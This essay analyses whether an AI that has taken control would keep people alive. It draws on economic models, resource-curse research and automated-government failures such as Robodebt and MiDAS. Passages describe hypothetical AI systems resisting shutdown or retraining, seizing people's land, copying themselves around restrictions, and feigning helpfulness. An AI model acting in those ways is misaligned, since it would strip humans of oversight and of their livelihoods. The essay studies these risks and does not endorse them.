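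Davidson also tried to construct the best case for the view he was criticising. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival powers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they spend part of the resources they control on worthless goals of their own. People who tolerate this get ahead of people who don't, so ideologies that justify it spread. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies stop selling those that give unwelcome warnings. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. It also involves misalignment, so it doesn't show that perfectly obedient systems would produce the same result. He also tried to construct a version without misalignment, which he found coherent but less of a threat.

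He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about the people at the top. Both sides think governments and firms could stop needing nearly everyone else. If a few hundred people kept control of the machines, this would not be AI rule, but everyone else would depend just as much on their rulers' goodwill.

### The intelligence curse and the evidence from oil states

No state has ever been able to do without its people, but some have needed them less than others. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the future under AI with life in countries that depend on oil or minerals. Such countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. This may be partly because a government with oil to sell gains little by educating its citizens. Frankel, in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*,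 adds that such a government doesn't have to raise taxes, so it has no need to encourage democracy.

In the intelligence curse, AI takes the place of oil. States and companies that get their income from AI lose their incentive to invest in people. Parents might still want a human teacher for their children, for example, but nobody in power would gain by paying for the school. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one caused by oil. Oil runs out, and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries. AI would keep improving and could eventually do those jobs too.

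Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to provide shares as large as oil does in those two countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun.

Poverty in resource-rich countries is only weak evidence that their rulers neglect people. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, discusses another possible cause, Dutch disease. Exports of oil or minerals push up the value of the currency, so the country's other industries can no longer compete abroad. That could make people poorer even under a government that cared about them.

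The evidence on democracy bears more directly on the argument, and political scientists disagree about it. Many studies found that dictatorships with more oil were less likely to become democracies. But Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and researchers who compare countries can mistake the effects of those differences for the effect of oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no evidence of a resource curse, according to a reply by Andersen and Ross. Haber and Menaldo's earlier draft (2008) also found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and weaker democracy.

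Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil might harm democracy only in certain places or periods, such as after oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialise, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all.

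Norway is the best-known exception. It remains a strong democracy even though its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, long before it found oil.

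Norway's example counts against any claim that a government protects people only as long as it needs their taxes. But about 70% of Norway's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work and serve in its army and police. The example shows that good institutions can survive when a state becomes somewhat less dependent on its people, but not that they would survive if the state needed nobody.

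### Armies, revolts and the right to vote

Many countries extended the vote during or soon after major wars. Ticchi and Vindigni offer an explanation in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008). Mass armies win only if conscripts fight hard, and conscripts fight harder if they expect to gain from victory. A ruling elite can promise them a share of the country's wealth, but it might break the promise after the war. Giving conscripts the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then use it to protect their share. In *Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues use the term "quid-pro-quo mechanism" for the idea that conscription leads to democracy through such an exchange.

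The theory explains the timing of reforms, but wars also topple governments and empty treasuries, so the timing alone can't show that the need for soldiers was the cause. Conscription doesn't always bring equality. Prussia's elections gave richer men's votes more weight from 1849 to 1918, and it conscripted men throughout that time.

Fear of revolution has better statistical support. It is hard to measure how threatened a government feels, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutionary events in other countries as a stand-in. They reasoned that news of an uprising abroad encourages rebels at home and alarms their rulers. They studied two groups of European countries between 1820 and 1938 and accounted for income, education, inequality, war and other possible causes of reform.

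Aidt and Jensen found that one additional revolutionary event in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a voting reform. For a country that otherwise had a 5% chance of reform, that would mean a chance of about 8.4%. They also found some evidence that war led to reform.

Something the researchers didn't measure might explain these results. For example, countries that were ready for democracy anyway may also have been more exposed to revolutions abroad. Aidt and Jensen calculate that such hidden differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to fully account for the main result. They consider that highly implausible, but accept that readers may treat the figures as correlations.

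If they are right, people won the vote partly because they could cause unrest. In Aidt and Jensen's model, elites can also choose repression, which becomes more attractive as it gets easier. AI police and soldiers could make it much easier, so this evidence supports the worry of Kulveit and colleagues.

However, how people gained the vote does not show whether they would lose it once the original reason has gone. Britain, France and the United States all ended conscription in the twentieth century or soon after, and none took the vote from the men it no longer called up. Rights can outlast the need that helped create them, at least while citizens remain useful in other ways and can still defend those rights.

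### Selectorate theory

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed selectorate theory to explain why some leaders provide public services and others mainly enrich their friends. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. If he depends on 1,000 officers, he can give each of them $1 million. If he depends on 10 million voters, he can give each only $100, and he will probably please them more by building hospitals.

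According to this theory, leaders protect the people whose support they need, whether or not they also need their labour. If machines did all the work in a democracy, the government would still have to satisfy voters as long as they could remove it. Under AI rule they couldn't, so a ruler that also needed no human officials or soldiers would have no people in its winning coalition.

Dictatorships with oil provide a rough test, and Drago and Laine quote a comparison of two of them by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s. In Oman, the death rate among children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant death rate fell only from 263 to 109, and most people there remained very poor.

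A theory based only on how many supporters a dictator needs cannot easily explain why Oman did so much better. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy off the population with public services. Drago and Laine accept this but think such concessions would be unreliable under advanced AI, because a ruler could spot nearly every threat early and defeat an uprising with drones. The comparison covers only two countries. The theory about numbers of supporters is also hard to test more widely, because countries where leaders need many supporters usually also have free newspapers, independent courts and other things that could explain their better services.

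### People whom the state does not need today

Most rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners and on disabled people who cannot work, although many of these people pay little tax and none of them will fight in a war. This spending would be hard to explain if governments protected only the people they needed.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between people's deliberate control of a government and the government's implicit dependence on them. Both can protect people who don't work. Pensioners and most disabled people can vote. They also have relatives who work, and workers want to know that they will be looked after if they grow old or fall ill, so a government that needs workers has a reason to look after people who don't work. Many voters and officials also think it would be wrong to abandon these people, whatever the cost.

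A government's treatment of people it considers a burden can depend on whether others object. From 1939, Nazi Germany murdered disabled people in institutions and presented them in propaganda as a burden on the nation. In August 1941 it stopped the main gassing programme after protests by clergy and relatives, whose support it wanted during the war, but it went on killing patients by other means.

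States today protect pensioners and disabled people, so a person doesn't have to be useful to the state to be protected by it. But these people have always lived among others whom the state did need, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if nobody was useful. If an AI ruler needed no one, pensioners' children would have no more influence over it than the pensioners themselves, and their protection would depend on whether the ruler cared about people.

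## Would an AI ruler gain by keeping people alive and productive?

An AI ruler that cared nothing for people might still look after them if it profited from their work. Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines would one day rule over people and that people would probably be better off for it. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs were to people. He reasoned that owners mostly treat their animals kindly because owners depend on the animals, and that machines would likewise depend on people to build, fuel and repair them and to turn their scrap into new machines.

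The comparison with animals offers limited comfort, since people eat some of the animals they depend on. Butler thought machines could not do that to people. He also saw that machines would have a reason to be kind only until they could reproduce without human help. He considered that day remote but noted that people had every interest in bringing it closer, and he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. Economists have recently built models that show how much depends on whether machines still need people.

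### A selfish ruler that collects taxes

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people produce. They can't punish it or escape from it. Each year it can buy their zinc, tax them by taking some of it, or seize everything. It never buys, because it can get zinc without payment by taxing, so it chooses between taxing and seizing.

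Seizing brings in more at first. But people who have just lost everything have little reason to produce much the following year. Let S be the ruler's gain from seizing everything in the first year, s its smaller yearly gain afterwards, and T the amount it could collect in tax every year. The discount factor δ measures the ruler's patience from one year to the next. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), while seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

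δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

In an invented example where S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, a ruler that taxes instead of seizing gives up 70 in the first year and gains an extra 20 in every later year. Taxing is worth at least as much as seizing if the discount factor δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. When δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizing 190, but when δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and seizing 110.

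Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an "encompassing interest", meaning that a ruler secure enough to collect taxes for decades gains when its subjects prosper. Such a ruler might limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate, because people produce more when they expect to keep some of what they make.

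Life under this ruler could still be very bad. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, and that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education only as far as they increased what the owner could extract. Someone too old or ill to work produces nothing to tax, so under the model the ruler has no reason to feed her unless her relatives would work less hard if it let her starve.

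### When the ruler can replace people

The argument assumes that the ruler's income falls after it seizes everything, which makes sense if only people can produce the zinc. But a ruler with enough robots could clear people off their land and use the land and energy for itself.

Thompson doesn't work through this case, but his formula can be extended to it. Using the same invented numbers, suppose the ruler could earn 40 a year from people's land and energy after replacing them. Taxing would then pay only if δ were at least 70/60, which is impossible because a discount factor can't be greater than 1. Seizing brings in more every year, 100 rather than 30 in the first year and 40 rather than 30 after that, so it is better however patient the ruler is.

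| Ruler's yearly income after seizing everything | Lowest δ at which taxing pays, if S = 100 and T = 30 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 40 | None |

Patience can even make a ruler more likely to replace people. Suppose that building the robots costs 200 in the first year, leaving the ruler with a net loss of 100 that year. An impatient ruler would keep taxing people to avoid that loss. A ruler with a discount factor above about 0.93 would replace them, because the extra 10 a year would eventually repay the investment. A long-lived ruler, which Thompson finds reassuring, is therefore the kind most likely to replace people.

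He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the ruler, they can't leave, and the ruler is short-sighted. This holds only while people are worth more to the ruler than whatever could replace them. Even a far-sighted ruler would have no selfish reason to keep them alive if it had a better use for their land.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that is indifferent to what people own. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, though it might harm them in other ways, such as through pollution, and that they might be able to pay it to stop. But an AI that needs nothing people can offer is hard to bribe, and it might also want the space they live in. It could still spare them if it cared about them slightly, since sparing them might take only a tiny share of its resources, but they would then survive because of its concern for them rather than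 because of their work.

### Rival rulers and trade on credit

People might do better under several AI rulers than under one. In another version of Thompson's model, equally strong AI systems each control a territory, and people can move between territories. If one ruler takes everything, some of its subjects flee to a rival that takes less, and the first ruler's income falls permanently. A patient ruler therefore takes only part of what people produce. The condition has the same form as before, but s is now the yearly income left after people have fled.

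This protection fails if the rulers collude or close their borders. It also depends on each ruler wanting more subjects. If robots can do all the work, a ruler would have to house and feed refugees without needing their labor.

Thompson's bleakest case is a ruler that can take from people only once, so it has no future taxes to protect. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. The ruler may then gain more by paying them now for goods they will make later. Thompson bases this case on Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

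The ruler pays in advance if its discount factor for the delay before delivery is at least I/E, where I is its gain from ignoring people and E is its gain from trade. For example, if ignoring people would bring it 15 and trade would bring it 20, the discount factor must be at least 0.75.

The strategy works because nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet. But farmland, mines and power stations already exist, and a ruler could seize them whether or not people went on working. The ruler might also force people to work, which this version of the model does not include.

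### Comparative advantage and working horses

In a footnote, Thompson gives a possible answer to the problem of replacement. He suggests that an AI might leave zinc production to people even if it could do the job better, because its computing power would be more valuable elsewhere, for example in designing nanomachines. This argument applies comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in the nineteenth century.

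Suppose an AI system can produce either 1,000 circuit designs or 100 baskets of food in a day, while a person can produce either one design or one basket. The AI gives up ten designs for each basket it produces, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades five designs for one of the person's baskets, it saves five designs, and the person gets five designs for a day's work instead of one. Both would gain even if the AI were millions of times faster than the person at both tasks, as long as its advantage was larger in one than in the other.

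Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. The AI buys food in this example because its time is scarce, but people or AI systems can make more machines. If a machine can do a person's daily work for $2 worth of electricity and wear, and anyone can build more of them, no employer will pay a person more than $2 a day. Someone who needs $5 a day for food and shelter is better off with $2 than with nothing, but will still go hungry.

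The principle also compares trading with leaving the other party alone. A ruler can instead take what the other party owns, and gains from trade don't show that trading is more profitable than taking it.

Working horses illustrate the danger. They could pull loads as well as ever after tractors and lorries arrived, and a farmer with a tractor could still find useful work for a horse. But that work was often worth less than the hay, the stable and the land needed to grow the hay, so owners stopped replacing their horses. Butler had used the horse as an example of an animal whose usefulness would protect it.

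Unlike horses, people can learn new trades and live off their property. Under AI rule, though, they would keep that property only if the ruler let them.

### Wages under advanced AI

Economists disagree about what advanced AI would do to wages, even if markets keep working and people keep their property. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of as it grows, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Producing food and energy might be bottleneck work, and hospitality and crafts might be supplementary.

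In the model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Restrepo explains why comparative advantage doesn't leave any of it to people alone. If people alone did an essential task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the whole economy, so it would make sense to use computing power for that task too.

People may still work alongside the machines, and their wages don't fall to zero. A worker saves the computing power that would otherwise be needed to do her job, and she earns what that computing power is worth:

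wage = A × CEU

Here A is the output of one unit of computing power, and CEU is the number of units needed to replace the worker. If each unit produces $2 of output an hour and replacing her would take ten units, she earns $20 an hour. People still working in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise employers would automate those jobs. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, Restrepo thinks most human work isn't important enough to bother replacing.

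Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before advanced AI, but labour's share of total income would approach zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Even at the higher estimate for the brain, ten billion people would add only about one part in 10^26 to the computers' total.

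These results look good for workers, but they weaken the hope that an AI ruler would need people, because such an economy would lose almost nothing if all human labour disappeared. In the terms of Thompson's model, the ruler's tax income from people would be tiny compared with its other income, so even a small gain from using their land could outweigh it. Restrepo's workers don't face this danger because his model is a competitive market with no ruler who can take their property. His main model also has only labour and computing power as inputs, so it can't show whether people could afford scarce land.

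In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on the paper, Benzell and Fradkin relate the paper to the common comparison between people living with AI and ants living with people. Some argue that an AI would find it useful to trade even with something as weak as an ant, because the AI's time would always have other uses. But people who want to build a house on an anthill rarely consider whether the ants could work for them.

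Other models give different results for wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds that, with fixed amounts of labour and capital, wages first rise as automation spreads and then fall. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) concludes that wages fall to zero once AI has fully replaced human labour. But its wage formula doesn't support this, because under the usual assumption of diminishing returns, each worker's wage rises as the number of human workers falls.

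People might remain useful for longer if some work proves hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that mathematics is often easier for machines than moving and handling objects. If essential physical work takes too much computing power to automate, people keep doing it and retain a share of total income, perhaps indefinitely if computing power stops growing. That would give an AI ruler a reason to keep people fit enough for manual labour.

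*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check what AI systems do, because unchecked work can look valuable while doing damage. Companies that serve human customers may need this checking, but an AI ruler pursuing its own goals might have no use for people who check whether its work is good for humans.

### Natural selection among AI systems

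Helpful behaviour could also become common without any AI system calculating that it benefits from helping. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether natural selection would favour AI systems that help people. Training produces AI systems that differ from one another. They compete for computing power and money, and some are copied more than others, so behaviour that leads to more copies spreads.

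In the model, each copy of an AI system either uses a fraction of its resources to help people or uses all of them to make more copies. If helping only made humanity richer, every family of AI systems would benefit, including those that did nothing for people. The unhelpful families would then grow faster because they put all their resources into copying. Selection favours helpfulness only if people specifically reward the systems that help.

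Lo and Zhao find such a reward in the way people respond to failures. Copies in the same family share software and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them at once. If people mainly repair the helpful copies, helping works like insurance: it slows a family's growth in normal times but improves its chance of recovery after a failure. When repairs are the only reward, and people repair helpful copies more often than unhelpful ones, selection favours this share of helpful copies:

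f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a + h)/(2a − 1)

Here p is the probability of a failure in each cycle of training and use. The accuracy of people's support, a, is the probability that they repair a helpful copy, while 1 − a is the probability that they repair an unhelpful one. The autonomy ratio, h, is the family's own capacity to recover divided by the capacity people provide. The share can't be more than 1, and if the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no helpfulness.

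Suppose p is 0.02 and c is 0.10. If people always repair the right copies and the AI systems can't recover by themselves, selection favours helpful behaviour in 20% of copies. That share falls to zero if people's accuracy in choosing which copies to repair drops to about 86%. It also falls to zero, even with perfect accuracy, once the systems' own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of the capacity people provide.

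Neither condition is likely to last on its own. AI systems can invest in their own repairs, and once this protects them with fewer resources than helping people does, selection favours systems that stop helping. The number of AI systems can also grow until people can do too few repairs per system to matter. Accurate support is hard to sustain because somebody has to do the work of finding out which systems are helpful. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the people who leave that work to others do better, and eventually nobody does it.

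People may also die out if only some copies are helpful. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies increase human population growth and unhelpful ones reduce it, and that both effects become stronger as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If one helpful copy does as much good as one unhelpful copy does harm, and these effects can grow without limit, at least half of the copies would have to help for people to survive. In the example above, selection never favours a helpful share above 20%, so people would eventually die out if the AI population could keep growing fast enough without them.

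Part of the model supports Butler. If AI systems can't recover from failures without people, they can't drive the human population to zero. As the population shrinks, people can repair fewer systems, so failures reduce the number of AI systems and the harm to people eases.

If the systems can recover without help, the result may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that began in the same state but had failures at different times. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing.

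People can also restrict the spread of AI systems they judge unhelpful, but harsher restrictions aren't always better. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, genuine helpfulness does best when the penalty cuts the number of new copies of a system that looks unhelpful by about 12% to 56%. People sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake, so a penalty harsher than that favours systems that use resources to look helpful without being so.

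The effect can also disappear quickly once people lose control. In another example, helping uses 5% of a system's resources, people repair systems regardless of how they behave, and AI systems go through 50 generations in one human generation. Over that human generation, the ratio of fully helpful systems to fully selfish ones falls by more than 90%.

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities involved. They also acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate the selection pressures and influence the people who judge them. The model is most relevant before AI rule, while people can still decide which systems to repair. Withholding repairs would do little harm to an AI ruler that controlled its own power stations and chip factories.

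### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using the law to give people and advanced AI systems more to gain from peace than from conflict. They think the two would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. An AI company has a strong reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals only partly match its own. The system has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to act against it.

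In an invented example, each side gets 50 if they leave each other alone. If only one attacks, it gets 60 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 20. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 60 is more than 50 and 20 is more than nothing.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with legal penalties would do little good because it already expects to be shut down. Promising not to shut it down wouldn't be enough either. People couldn't convince the AI that they would keep the promise as AI became more capable, and any such protection would help one side at the other's expense.

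Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might sell people a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. Courts could enforce many small contracts like this, but not a single treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because the victims of a breach might not survive to sue. Each completed trade would make both sides richer and give them more to lose from a war.

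If future trade is worth another 30 to each side in the example, mutual peace brings each side 80, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 60. A side that expects peace therefore does better by staying peaceful. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so fear could still lead to war even with the gains from trade.

The main objection is that people may have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer that people may remain better than AI at some valuable tasks for a while, and that comparative advantage could keep trade worthwhile after that. Restrepo's model partly supports this reply, because human work keeps a positive value in it. But that value must be high enough to make peace better for the AI than attacking. If trade were worth only 5 to the AI in the example, peace would bring it 55, and attacking would again be better. The more the AI could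 gain from people's land and energy, or from no longer having to fear them, the more valuable their work would have to be.

Property rights could also help AI systems legally outbid people for land and energy. Salib and Goldstein say these rights are not a cure-all, and they consider giving AI systems legal duties as well. Both the rights and the duties depend on courts that can enforce a judgment against an AI. They might help prevent a conflict that would end in AI rule, but an AI ruler that nobody could force to comply would keep its contracts with people only as long as it chose to.

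## People harmed for the sake of a target: the argument and the record of automated government

An AI ruler with no designs on people's land or labour might still harm some of them while trying to do good. Governments already work towards numbers such as waiting times, crimes solved and overpayments recovered, and an AI ruler would probably need some measure of success too. The argument that this would make people expendable has four premises:

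1. The ruler pursues a target it can measure.
2. The target leaves out something people need, or gives it too little weight.
3. The ruler reaches the target in a way that harms some people.
4. Nobody can overrule it.

The first three premises often hold under human government. For example, a hospital judged on how quickly it treats patients once they are inside has a reason to keep them waiting outside in ambulances. But a minister can drop a bad target, so the danger specific to AI rule comes mainly from the fourth premise.

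*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines an extreme version of the argument, the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. People could try to prevent this by getting the goal exactly right or by restricting what the AI may do. The paper argues that an AI could get around restrictions by copying itself or by building other agents that the restrictions didn't cover. The hypothesis concerns optimisation without limit, so it doesn't show how much harm an AI would do by pursuing an ordinary target with moderate effort.

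### Russell's cancer example

The cancer example that Thorstad put to GPT-4o comes from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). In Russell's version, the system quickly finds millions of drugs that might work, then gives everyone tumours so it can test all the drugs at once.

The obvious fault is that the target measures welfare wrongly, by counting only the time until a cure. Correcting the measure might not be enough. Suppose a ruler can choose between three plans to cure cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year. All the other numbers in this example are invented.

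| Plan | Years until a cure | Deaths in the trials | Cancer deaths before the cure | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone tumours | 1 | 1 billion | 10 million | 1.01 billion |
| Give tumours to a million people against their will | 10 | 1 million | 100 million | 101 million |
| Test only on volunteers who already have cancer | 30 | None | 300 million | 300 million |

An AI ruler that counts only speed in finding a cancer cure would give everyone tumours. If its designers made it count every death equally, it would give tumours to a million unwilling people, because that plan leads to the fewest deaths. It would then count deaths correctly but let a large benefit to some people justify killing others. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar complaint about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. One person may sensibly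 accept pain now for a greater benefit later, but Rawls objected to treating a whole society as if it were one person.

The ruler would test only on volunteers if it followed a rule against experimenting on people without their consent. Medical ethics already has such a rule, but in the example, following it leads to 199 million more deaths than the forced trials would. Designers who wanted the rule would have to make the ruler keep it even when breaking it would save lives. In *I, Robot* and similar stories, a rule protecting individuals turns into one protecting humanity as a whole.

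### Whether a language model would make the same mistake

Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini raised an objection in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). Many earlier AI systems learned from a numerical reward, and designers often failed to put what they wanted into a number. A language agent uses a language model to plan and stores its goals and beliefs in ordinary words, so people can give it a goal in English and read its plans. It also has enough common sense to know that someone who asks for a cancer cure doesn't want people to be given tumours.

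The usual reply is that a system can understand an aim without having it, a point Carlsmith makes about capable systems in general. Reading an agent's written plans also helps only if those plans guide its behaviour.

Instructions in ordinary language can be incomplete too. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that users may forget to specify what an agent should leave unchanged. The paper suggests that agents could ask questions when unsure or act cautiously by default. These remedies are sensible while people are in charge, but an AI ruler could ignore the answers to its questions.

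Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's objection is strongest against the case where a ruler pursues a wrong measure of welfare. It does less to rule out the forced trials, because a ruler could understand that people object to them and still think the lives saved justified them.

Governments have used software that wrongly accused large numbers of people, even though human officials understand ordinary language and have common sense. Three cases are especially well documented.

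### Robodebt in Australia

The Australian government introduced the scheme known as Robodebt to recover money. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the 2023 report of a public inquiry, describes it as a 2015 budget measure aimed at supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11.

Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a full year. The software spread the recorded income evenly over the period and compared the result with what people had reported. A student might earn nothing for six months while claiming benefits, then stop claiming and earn $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Averaging would give her an income of $1,000 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

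This error was predictable. According to ANU Reporter, a magazine of the Australian National University, Professor Whiteford analysed official data and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income during the scheme. Many people also received benefits for only part of a year. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016.

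Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to a Federal Court judge's figures reported in The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

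People could appeal to a tribunal. Numerous decisions at its first level rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision settled one person's debt, and the tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at that level. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended publishing the important ones and making sure that senior officials saw them. The commission also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, according to The New Daily (2023).

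A court challenge ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in the Federal Court of Australia that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it called the affair a "shameful chapter" in the running of social security. The government paid $112 million on top of withdrawing the debts and refunding the money it had collected.

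Evidence from the royal commission later led the claimants to reopen the case. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) and noted that ministers and officials had failed to find out that the scheme was unlawful. About 125,000 registered claimants will share another $475 million. The scheme was meant to recover money but ended up losing it. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

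### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan had already made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. The state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors thought it was missing overpayments and failing to collect penalties (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In October 2013, the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

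Employers reported wages by the quarter. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread those wages over every week of the quarter, even if a claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. When its figures didn't match the claimant's, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire and asked for a reply within ten days. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, automatically produced a finding of fraud, according to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw.

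Grant Bauserman claimed unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. According to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time, but six months later the agency took his tax refund. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits and had concealed nothing, and it later returned his money. Others lost their homes or went bankrupt, according to Carr.

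The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reports that it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 made after the computer referred the case to an investigator, or about 44,000 in total. Carr gives the system's error rate as 93%, but that figure dates from before the review was finished.

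The state said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Averaging wages still led to many wrong fraud findings, even where staff took part. Partway through its review of the cases involving staff, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of reversals to averaged wages (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). A human check is little help if the person checking relies on the same bad figures.

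Claimants had 30 days to protest, and could then go to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and the courts. Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. Some people may not have known they had anything to appeal. Teddy Broe, who sued alongside Bauserman, said he never received the messages from the agency, which claimed more than $8,000 from him.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer in charge of policy at the agency, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice went "unheeded" (*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). Meanwhile, the state's fund of penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, according to the Wisconsin Law Review.

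The agency's director turned off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Department of Labor concluded that the practice broke federal rules. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, and in 2024 about 3,000 of them won a $20 million settlement. But the federal appeals court held that two supervisors, including Geskey, were immune from the claims of the four people still suing them.

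### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Starting in 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to estimate how likely each application for childcare benefit was to contain errors. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor, and in 2020 the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

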